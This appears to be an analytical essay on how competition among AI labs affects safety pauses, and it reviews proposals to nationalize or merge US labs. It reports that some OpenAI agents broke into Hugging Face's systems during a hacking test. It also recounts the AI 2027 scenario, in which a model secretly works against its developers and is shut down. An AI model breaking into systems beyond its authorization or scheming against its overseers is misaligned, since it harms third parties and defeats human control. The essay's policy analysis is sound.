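Competition between a country's own companies may be shortening its lead over other countries. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), describes how competitors learn from a model's release. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Labs can also train their models on a competitor's outputs, which is known as distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Moonshot attributes the progress of its Kimi models to its own designs. Whoever is right, a company that rushes out a model to beat a domestic rival also lets foreign rivals learn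 from it sooner.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

All three leading labs have published frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they require. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It also requires safeguards during development for a model at the higher "Critical" level.

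The same version says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and sought comment from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

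The conditions are stricter than the critics' summary suggests, but OpenAI decides whether all four are met. One is also easy to meet, because if a competitor has already released a dangerous model, a second may add little to the total risk, and each lab could reason that its own contribution is small. The requirement to announce any adjustment is the most useful, since outsiders could at least see the change. Some of the safeguards go beyond the law, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and nothing else requires OpenAI to keep those.

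Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written similar clauses before OpenAI did. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic argued that its own addition to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

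Anthropic has gone furthest in changing a promise, and its change is the clearest case in the frameworks of a lab giving up a safety pledge and citing rivals as the reason. In its first policy, of September 2023, it committed to pausing whenever its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. In the 2026 version, it replaced this with the narrower commitment to delay, which lapses if a competitor is close behind.

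Conditional promises have some value, because a lab that says it will be careful if the others are tells them what they need to do. Anthropic's promise to match strong safety measures across the industry is one example. But such promises bind nobody if even one lab refuses to be careful. None of the clauses depends on whether the careless competitor is American or Chinese.

### Less time for testing, more releases

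The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine new models, whereas a GPT-4 tester had been given six months. OpenAI had no close competitor when it released GPT-4 but had at least two by 2025, so shorter tests are what one would expect if competition causes labs to cut testing.

There are more innocent explanations. OpenAI had automated many of its tests by then, and a company that releases an improved model every few months has fewer changes to examine each time. Days of testing may be enough for a small upgrade, but are unlikely to be enough for a model with abilities that nobody has looked for before. Automated tests also only find what their designers thought to include.

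Releases have also come faster. Six models set records on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and September 2025, and another seven did in the nine months to June 2026. OpenAI regained the lead 16 days after Google took it in March 2025, and 23 days after Google took it again that November. OpenAI may have planned both release dates long before, but a company with a finished model can choose to release it just after a rival takes the lead.

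In the autumn of 2026 the labs were publicly calling for restraint. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary on the Kimi K3.1 Pro release, She Zongming (2026) wrote scornfully that American companies had made a show of demanding brakes on frontier AI while taking turns to release the leading model. He was defending Chinese labs against the charge that they had fallen behind, so he had a reason to mock their rivals, but his account of the releases is correct. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon in October.

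Calling for a slowdown did not make any of these companies hold back its flagship that autumn. The labs may still have been sincere. Hassabis and Amodei had said in January that they would like a slower pace if everyone kept to it, and a person can want that and still race while there is no agreement.

### When OpenAI did slow down

OpenAI has also given an example of restraint. In July 2026 some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which discussed the break-in and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI promised tighter security in its research environments, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and more alignment research. *OpenAI is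 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, which is a serious expense, and that the company was rewriting its safety framework.

OpenAI says it also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for a time to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position. The account comes from *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary of a post by the company and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. OpenAI argues that a lab which holds back alone can lose ground. It proposes shared thresholds at which every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further, but does not specify where the first threshold would lie or how a lab would pass it.

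The pause does not seem to have weakened OpenAI's position much. On 1 September, two weeks after the first warning, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. The company released Astra that month with stronger safeguards, and in October Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index with Claude Opus 5.5. So, despite competition, OpenAI was able to pause and adopt a costly safeguard after a public embarrassment. But during a six-month pause, such as Aschenbrenner imagined, almost every record in the table would have fallen to a domestic competitor.

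### An experiment with pairs of players

Company histories can't show what a lab would have done without rivals. Experiments can control the conditions, though only with much smaller stakes. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a game in which two companies race to develop a technology. The analysis covered the choices of 338 participants from 172 pairs.

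In each round, the two players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, and the two split the prize if they were level.

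A player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who chose it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, each player gets 59 points if both always choose Safe. If both always choose Unsafe and the maximum risk is 60%, each can expect only about 27. But each player is tempted to break mutual safety, because one who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who never does will win the whole prize with a setback risk of under 7%, and can expect about 103 points.

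Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, and it did not.

The clearest other pattern was that players responded to their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

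The finding in the paper's title has weaker support. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the analysis (*p* = 0.113). It also depended on the previous round. When a player had chosen Unsafe and their opponent had chosen Safe, the paper's coefficients imply that being ahead made the player slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

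Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again with new players, as they acknowledge. They also warn that the associations do not prove that one round's choice caused the next. The participants were not managers of AI companies, and 44% of them were from South Africa. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a catastrophe in a real race could hurt everyone. Most importantly, every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition.

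In their theoretical work, Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms may hold back if each expects the other to, and race if each expects a race. The players behaved roughly this way, tending to answer safe choices with safe ones. The same habit means that one lab's shortcut can spread to the others, even if none of them likes taking risks.

### Can companies compete to be safer?

Competition might also improve safety. Anthropic describes a "race to the top", in which a company that shows a safety measure is practical puts pressure on its competitors to adopt it, because customers, staff and regulators will ask why they haven't. Arbel and Tokson argue that buyers care about a model's reliability and cost as well as how clever it is, and that without the idea of a race against China, labs would strike a more careful balance, if only to avoid liability.

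Safety frameworks are the best example of labs copying each other's safeguards. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and no American law required them to. Labs also copy exceptions. Anthropic added an exception concerning competitors in October 2024, and Google DeepMind followed in February 2025 and OpenAI in April.

Rivals are more likely to copy a safety measure if buyers can see its benefits. A company loses customers if its model deletes their files, so it has a commercial reason to prevent that. Buyers can't tell whether a model would pursue the wrong goals once it was far more capable, so a company gains few customers by spending six months finding out. The race to the top is therefore least likely to produce the long delays that safe racing depends on.

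In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their systems. Anthropic gave up sales of its best product in a market where leads last weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, while Anthropic was still restricting access to Mythos, and took the top of Epoch AI's index. On 9 June, after about two months of restriction, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. It had added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro. But Anthropic kept part of the restriction. In November it released Fable 5.2 to all its paying customers and reserved Mythos 5.2, a counterpart without safeguards, for vetted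 groups (Linford 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*).

OpenAI's release of Astra in September resembles what Anthropic did in June, when it put a dangerous model on general sale with extra safeguards. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but the record does not show that Anthropic's example was decisive. OpenAI's framework had required safeguards for Critical models since April 2025, a year before Mythos, and the company attributed its caution to the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's own abilities.

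Meanwhile, other developers matched some of the capabilities Anthropic had withheld. Bogaart and colleagues reported that by November the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working from published security fixes that had not yet reached users. The tests took place offline, and the same method failed against Chrome, so GLM 5.3 may not match Mythos. Still, anyone could download a model with serious hacking skills seven months after Anthropic had judged such skills too dangerous to release. Holding back gave defenders some months to repair their software, as Anthropic intended, and did not require any rival's cooperation. But a delay for the sake of alignment protects people only if nobody else builds the dangerous system in the meantime.

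### Domestic rivals, China, investors or optimism?

A company may cut its tests because it fears a domestic competitor, fears China, wants to please investors, or believes that its model is safe. The remedy depends on the reason. For example, merging the American labs would not remove competition from China, and no change in industry structure would correct overconfidence.

Arbel and Tokson blame labs' neglect of safety on the idea of a race with China, which they say either puts real pressure on the labs or gives them a convenient alibi. Their evidence about the government is good. The Trump administration rescinded the previous president's safety reporting requirements soon after taking office and named its AI plan "Winning the Race". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws cited China as the reason for it, both in Congress and in advertisements. This explains why American companies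 face few rules, but it doesn't show that fear of China makes a company shorten its own tests. The word "alibi" suggests that companies may have another motive.

The events of 2026 offer a weak test of whether fear of China sets the pace of American companies. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Chinese labs produced little that attracted attention until late October. One observer describes this as a gloomy period of more than two months, in which many people doubted whether Chinese models could still keep up. The lull should have eased any pressure from China, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship model after another. The test is weak because companies decide to train a model months before they release it, and Kimi K3 had just alarmed the American companies.

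In August, OpenAI rated its own model Critical, stopped training and accepted a large overhead for monitoring. Optimism alone does not explain those decisions well, though OpenAI was optimistic enough to conclude within weeks that its safeguards were sufficient. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have taken longer if Anthropic had not been level with it.

Pressure from investors is the hardest to separate from pressure from domestic rivals, because investors want the company to stay ahead of those rivals. An investor and a chief executive who both fear losing customers to Anthropic will ask for the same release date. A public record of launches and policies can't show who asked first, though internal emails or board minutes might.

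Anthropic says in its policy that competitors constrain it, and OpenAI says the same in its account of its pause. These statements are the most direct evidence of motive, but they are also the most flattering explanation the companies could give, because they blame someone else. Neither company's policy distinguishes between competitors at home and abroad. Epoch AI's figures show that in nine of the ten cases in the table, the first lab to pass the record-holder was American. A lab that sets its pace by its nearest competitor has therefore mostly been watching another American company, but with Kimi only two or three months behind, that may soon change.

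## What has been proposed to bring frontier AI under one organization?

If a lab that slows down alone falls behind, a country could remove the problem by having only one lab. Americans have proposed plans along these lines since at least 2023. Some proponents want to beat China, some want to protect the technology from spies, and some want to stop American companies from racing one another. The plans would give the state anything from complete ownership of the labs to 5% of their shares.

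State ownership and consolidation don't always go together. The US government owned two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, that competed for decades to design its nuclear weapons. A private company could also buy up its rivals without any state ownership. For safe racing, ownership matters less than who could order a pause and whether another domestic lab would then overtake the one that paused.

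### Full nationalization

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a handful of very rich men should not control it. He draws some of his evidence from the labs' staff. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

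Ackerman also attacks an Anthropic-backed draft bill that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a model in advance does not make smaller harms legal. His better point is that outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building something that could cause extinction or exaggerating its power in order to attract investors. But the government could find out by sending inspectors, without buying the companies.

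A state that owned every lab would own their models and computers, and could stop all training on the same day. Current shareholders would lose their companies. If the state kept the labs as separate organizations, their managers might still compete for budgets and prestige, as the weapons laboratories did, but they would no longer compete for customers, and the state could still tell them all to wait.

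### A government-led project

Aschenbrenner expected the state to take charge of frontier AI, though not necessarily by buying the companies. In *The Project*, a later essay in his 2024 series, he forecast that a government AGI project would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He described his main claim as a prediction rather than a recommendation, though he also called the project the only sane option.

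Aschenbrenner imagined a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and the labs would agree more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) to merge. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He considered his project unusually private for such a dangerous technology, since private companies make parts for American nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

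Officials would decide when to pause. Aschenbrenner imagined them considering a three-month delay because the alignment tests looked ambiguous, just as they learned from intelligence reports that China had stolen the model and was racing ahead. He thought regulation would be too slow for decisions like that, but he wasn't confident that a government project would make them well. Once the danger had passed, the companies could go back to selling civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

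Domestic rivalry was only one of his reasons for the merger, which would end that rivalry mainly as a by-product of competing with China. He worried that competition would push every lab through the intelligence explosion at full speed, and that Western labs would have to coordinate before they could use any of their lead for safety. But he thought that stopping Chinese espionage was almost enough to justify the project by itself. He also wanted the project to pool the West's scientists and chips to win.

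Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year working out how a US superintelligence project might operate, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they concluded that if a single department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. Most of the specialists doubted that the government could manage the work day to day, so the department would oversee security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while the labs supplied the expertise in a public-private partnership.

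The project would be difficult to fund. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, and a secure project would cost much more. The Harrises therefore want private investors to keep funding capabilities work and to receive profits from any model the project could sell safely. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

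According to a footnote, this could end the rivalry, or in Gan's terms, the contest for the prize. The scheme would concentrate investment in a single project, and investors might divide its revenue according to what each lab was worth when the labs merged. If one lab was worth $600 billion and another $400 billion, their investors would share the profits 60 to 40 whichever team made the next discovery.

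Harris and Harris say the project must be able to halt after a serious security breach, or if the AI looks too hard to control or oversight is close to failing. They leave open how many people would have to approve a major decision. They also think better intelligence on Chinese progress might give the United States the option of not building superintelligence at all, which it lacks today.

Their first priority, however, is a large lead over China. Security has to come before speed, because they believe Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs, so faster American research would also help China. The project would need a new data centre, because teams that looked into upgrading existing ones concluded it couldn't be done. It would also have to sabotage or delay Chinese AI projects from the start. The new data centre's energy use would be impossible to hide, so the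 authors expect China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project.

Competition between domestic companies may be one reason their security is poor. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that the company's leaders knew about the problem but feared that fixing it would put them behind. He was guessing about their motives, and the Harrises say that not everyone shares his view. If he is right, a merger would make it easier to protect the national lead as well as to use it.

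### A merger in the middle of a crisis

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a merger step by step. In the scenario, American companies together own 70% of the world's computing power for AI, including 20% owned by the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain. DeepCent, its Chinese competitor, controls about 10%. In August 2027 the White House draws up a plan to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's domestic competitors and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger.

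A few weeks later, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the company's best model, Agent-4, is working against them. The government sets up a committee of executives and officials to oversee the company. The scenario then has two endings. In one, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. In the other, OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds a weaker one whose reasoning people can read. Agent-4 had made AI research 70 times as fast, but its replacement makes it only 20 times as fast, so OpenBrain loses its two-month lead over DeepCent.

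In this second ending, the merger happens in November 2027. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry in emergencies, to close the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The heads of the other companies accept token payments and join the new leadership, in which five to ten executives share control with five to ten officials, including the president. The company heads agree partly to keep some power and partly because they distrust OpenBrain's safety record.

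By December OpenBrain is level with DeepCent but has five times as much computing power. By February its AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. Consolidation gives OpenBrain more computing power to go fast, which lets the United States regain the lead it just gave up to work on alignment. Consolidation has a different benefit in Gan's model, where a single lab can go slowly because no one is close behind.

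The merger is also easier to arrange than it would be today. In July 2027 the other American companies are about six months behind OpenBrain and have already failed to persuade the government to slow it down, so they have little to lose by joining. In a newer scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong domestic competitors only one month behind, a change the group made because several companies were contending for the lead at the start of 2026. A company one month behind may still expect to win, and would probably demand much more to give up. If two labs are level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in November 2026, the others have no obvious company to join.

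The scenario warns readers not to take its slowdown ending as a recommendation. The group that wrote it recommends a much slower pace. In July 2026, the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

### Public ownership of half of every lab

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public half of each large AI company through a one-time 50% tax paid in shares. It would cover AI companies with annual receipts of at least $200 million, and for a company such as Google it would take a stake only in the AI business (Broadband Breakfast). Companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax, as the think tank American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition*. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, reducing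 the existing shareholders' stake from 100% to 50%.

Under Sanders's bill, an independent commission would use the public's shares in AI companies to block decisions that hurt the public, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Sanders said that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". In an earlier op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he also called for the government to have equal representation on each company's board. The president would appoint the fund's seven board members, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

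The labs would keep their models and computers and go on competing for customers. But the fund would own the same share of every lab, so it would gain nothing if one overtook another. It could impose a common pause without merging the labs by using its votes to block the next big training run at all of them at once. Half the votes may be enough to stop a decision but not to force one through, so the fund's power would depend on which decisions came to a vote. For example, a board that approves only the annual budget could not easily stop a training run that starts between budget votes.

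Sanders wants public control and a share of the profits, and the commission would have to balance the two. The fund would pay dividends and support health care, education and housing. If the commission stopped the labs for six months, it might reduce the money for all of these.

### One project for only part of the work

Samuel Hammond, an economist, wanted to force companies to work together on the most dangerous research and leave the rest of their business alone. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he proposed a joint venture between the government and the top labs, with officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency in charge. He divided AI work into three tiers:

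- Green covers low-risk work with existing models, including nearly all commercial products. Companies could carry on as before.
- Orange covers models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model at the time. Companies would have to disclose their plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the models' weights private.
- Red covers the most dangerous research, including the largest training runs. Companies could do this only in secure data centres that the government owned and had cut off from outside networks.

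Officials could in effect order a pause in Red work by refusing access to the data centres. Companies would run their own Red projects there as well as working on a shared plan, so they could still race one another. Hammond hoped that sharing their plans and safety rules would "forestall the present arms-race dynamic".

He wanted to make AI safer without slowing down. The government would pay for models far stronger than companies could afford, so that researchers could study their dangers years before such models reached the market. He estimated that GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, while the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money. He admitted that his plan might produce a superintelligence by accident, but preferred to run that risk under controlled conditions. The risk would be a reason to reject the plan for anyone who thinks a superintelligence could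 not be contained.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has suggested a narrower monopoly. Only one organization could increase the computing power used for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data before developers refine it for particular skills and uses. That organization would also test its models for catastrophic risks and build the AI researchers it needed for its own work, but the law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five private companies would adapt its models, build products and sell access to them.

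The project would have no Western competitor in pre-training, so it would not need to rush to beat one. Competition in products would continue, which would prevent one organization from charging the whole world monopoly prices for AI. Davidson acknowledges that more work is needed to find out whether anyone could really limit the project's power in this way, and that a foreign rival could still put it under pressure.

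Much of the recent progress in AI, including reasoning models such as o1, has come from training done after pre-training. Companies that could do this training on a large scale might therefore keep racing even if they shared a base model. To prevent this, the monopoly would have to cover all large training runs, which would leave the companies with less to compete on.

### Manhattan Projects without a merger

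A call for a Manhattan Project may only be a call for money, not for a single organization. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year (MeriTalk, a news site on government technology). The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies priority.

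Under the recommendation, the companies would keep their models, and no new authority would decide when to pause. If several labs received contracts, they would have something else to compete for. According to Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), the recommendation suited the political mood in Washington, where both parties wanted to outcompete China and neither the Trump administration nor Congress planned much regulation.

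Two months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made a similar proposal in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president. It called for more than one "moonshot" programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the stated purpose of ensuring that America won. Both proposals deal with America's lead over other countries, and neither would stop American labs from racing each other.

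### Control without ownership

The state can also tighten its control one step at a time, an approach called soft nationalization. It might first require security clearances for the labs' staff, then restrict the labs' customers, put officials on their boards and limit their training runs. Each step would respond to a particular national security worry, and full ownership would be a last resort. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects something like this. He writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the scenario does not predict full nationalization, but that AI companies will end up in the same category as uranium miners. The government leaves those businesses in private hands and watches them closely.

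The effect on rivalry depends on which controls the government chooses. Security clearances make theft harder but don't slow anyone's competitors. A limit on training runs would be a common rule only if it covered every lab. In 2026 Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without owning any of the company, as Tom's Hardware noted in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. If the government delays only one company's model, that company is in Lab A's position.

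The Tom's Hardware article was about an offer OpenAI had made to the government. On 2 July 2026, days after the delay, the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. The government would get the shares for free and hold them through a new public fund (The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026)). Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

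OpenAI had first approached the White House about the idea more than a year earlier, and Trump had said in June that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing" (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026)). Trump also planned to invite 12 to 15 AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). In July the talks were still at an early stage, and it was unclear, according to the Financial Times, whether the other labs would be willing to take part.

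A 5% stake in OpenAI would not let the government stop a training run or outvote the other shareholders. OpenAI offered it mainly to share the wealth from AI and to win political support. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) linked the offer to rising political pressure on the company. Mike Masnick of Techdirt sees Trump's interest in such stakes as a demand for a cut in return for leaving the companies alone.

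The stake might even make the government less willing to slow the labs down. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a release. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public stake would lose about $4.3 billion, which is a small sum for a government. The political effect could be larger, because one idea was to put the shares into savings accounts for ordinary Americans, who would see their balances fall.

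Altman said in 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think this likely on the current course. Offering only 5% is consistent with sincerely holding that view, because OpenAI could not create a government project by itself, and if it alone handed itself over, its competitors would carry on.

### Which plans would end the race at home?

The table orders the proposals roughly by how much control they would give the state. Where a proposal doesn't specify something, the table gives the most natural reading.

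| Proposal | Owner of models and computers | Who could order a pause | Existing companies | Main aim | Domestic rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | The state | The government | The state takes them over | Safety and public control | Ends if the state merges the labs or gives them all the same orders |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | A joint venture with the government | The government | Merge, then return to civilian products | Security and beating China | Ends |
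| The Harrises' project | A public-private partnership | The project's leaders, under government supervision | May merge, and investors keep some profits | Security and a lead over China | Ends if every frontier lab joins |
| The merger in *AI 2027* | OpenBrain | A committee of executives and officials | Five close their AGI projects and sell computing power | Protecting the lead | Ends |
| Sanders's fund | Companies that the public half owns | A public commission, by blocking decisions | Stay separate | Public control and shared wealth | Continues, but one owner could restrain it |
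| Hammond's joint project | Companies, with state data centres for the riskiest work | Officials, for the riskiest work | Keep their commercial work | Safety | Continues in part |
| Davidson's monopoly | One organization for pre-training | That organization or its regulator | Build products on its models | Safety without a monopoly on products | Ends in pre-training |
| The US-China Commission's programme | Companies | Each company | Receive contracts | Speed | Continues |
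| OpenAI's 5% offer | Companies | Each company | Stay separate | Shared wealth and political support | Continues |

The plans that would merge the labs most completely come mainly from people who want to beat China or expect the government to want to. Hammond and Davidson, who care more about safety, would leave most of the companies' business alone and restrict only the dangerous part. Ackerman is the exception, since he wants the state to take over for the sake of safety.

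Safe racing needs an organization that can slow down and has a reason to. Aschenbrenner's plan and the Harrises' would both create one that could slow down, but they would also give it the country's best researchers, a huge supply of chips and orders to stay ahead of China. So its founders would have to write the conditions for a pause into its rules from the start. The Harrises make a start by listing three reasons to halt, but they don't specify how strong the evidence would have to be.

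A merger must also include every lab near the frontier, because in Gan's model most of the benefit comes from removing the last competitor. In *AI 2027*, five rival projects close at once. A joint venture between OpenAI and Anthropic that left out Google would still have a close domestic competitor, however much public money it received.

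## Would a single national project put safety first?

If a merger did take in every American frontier lab, the new project could stop for six months without another American lab overtaking it. But whether it stopped when safety required a pause would depend on who was in charge, what they wanted and how much they feared China.

The most thorough comparison of one project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They call it a rough research note, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident a merger would be good.

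### How much domestic rivalry would a merger remove?

Forethought expects that merging a country's AI companies into one project would reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much, because racing between separate companies may not be so bad. Government rules could restrain several companies at once. A merger would also end any race to the top, in which companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their competitors.

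This view of the alternative is optimistic, because the Trump administration has since rescinded the federal reporting requirements and the race to the top is weakest for precautions that customers can't see. Hadshar and Davidson accept that their conclusion could be wrong if regulation is very unlikely to work without a merger.

They also point out that teams inside one project could race each other. American weapons programmes had this problem. The government opened the Livermore laboratory in 1952, after Edward Teller and other physicists complained that Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. Later that decade the Army built the Jupiter missile and the Air Force built Thor, both with a range of about 1,500 miles. In 1956 the defence secretary gave the Air Force sole responsibility for operating land-based missiles of this range, but both designs still went into service.

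Teams within a national AI project might compete for chips, for promotion or to have their design chosen for the next big model. A team might play down a worrying test result to get its design chosen. But this rivalry is easier to control than rivalry between companies. No team could release a model by itself, and if the director told every team to stop, none would fall behind the others. Rival teams can also catch each other's mistakes. The nuclear weapons labs at Los Alamos and Livermore, for example, have long reviewed each other's weapons. So merging the companies' AI efforts would probably remove most of the domestic pressure against pausing, if someone at the top wanted to pause.

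### Would the national lead grow?

A single project could pool the labs' chips and work faster. Forethought explains that this might reduce racing, because a country that is further ahead has less reason to hurry later, when the systems are most dangerous. If pooling chips added four months to the eight-month lead in the earlier example, the country could stop for almost a year before its rival caught up.

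Forethought lists several other effects, most of which would shorten the lead:

| Effect of a merger | National lead | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One project uses all the chips | Longer | How much faster one large project works than several smaller ones |
| Security improves | Longer | Whether China steals less, or tries harder and steals as much |
| China merges its own labs | Shorter | How many chips China has and how quickly it can merge |
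| Bureaucracy increases | Shorter | Who manages the project |
| Fewer groups try out new ideas | Shorter | How much progress comes from competition |
| China interferes, for example by blockading Taiwan | Shorter | How threatening the project looks from Beijing |

Nobody has good estimates of these effects, and Forethought does not know whether the lead would grow or shrink overall.

China might gain more from merging its labs than the United States would. Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power. If three American labs and 13 Chinese labs each had an equal share of their country's total, each American lab would have about 43 times as much computing power as each Chinese lab. If both countries merged their labs, the American project would have only ten times as much as the Chinese one. Real labs are far from equal, so the change would probably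 be smaller. But the country whose chips are spread more thinly has more to gain by pooling them, and Beijing may be able to order a merger more easily than Washington.

Bureaucracy is usually an argument against a state project, and the delay it causes would only partly help safety. Some people who worry about superintelligence see that delay as an advantage because it would give the world more time. Delay makes AI safer if alignment research continues at its usual pace, but procurement rules and security clearances would slow alignment researchers too. Any delay also uses up the national lead. A project that lost a fifth of its speed to bureaucracy would use up its lead as fast as one that moved a fifth of its effort to alignment, but without producing the extra alignment research.

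### Would one project be harder to steal from?

A single project would have fewer security systems for spies to break into, more money to spend on each, and probably help from the government's own experts. But some weaknesses, such as the number of staff and buildings, grow with the size of a project. Forethought notes that a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones together.

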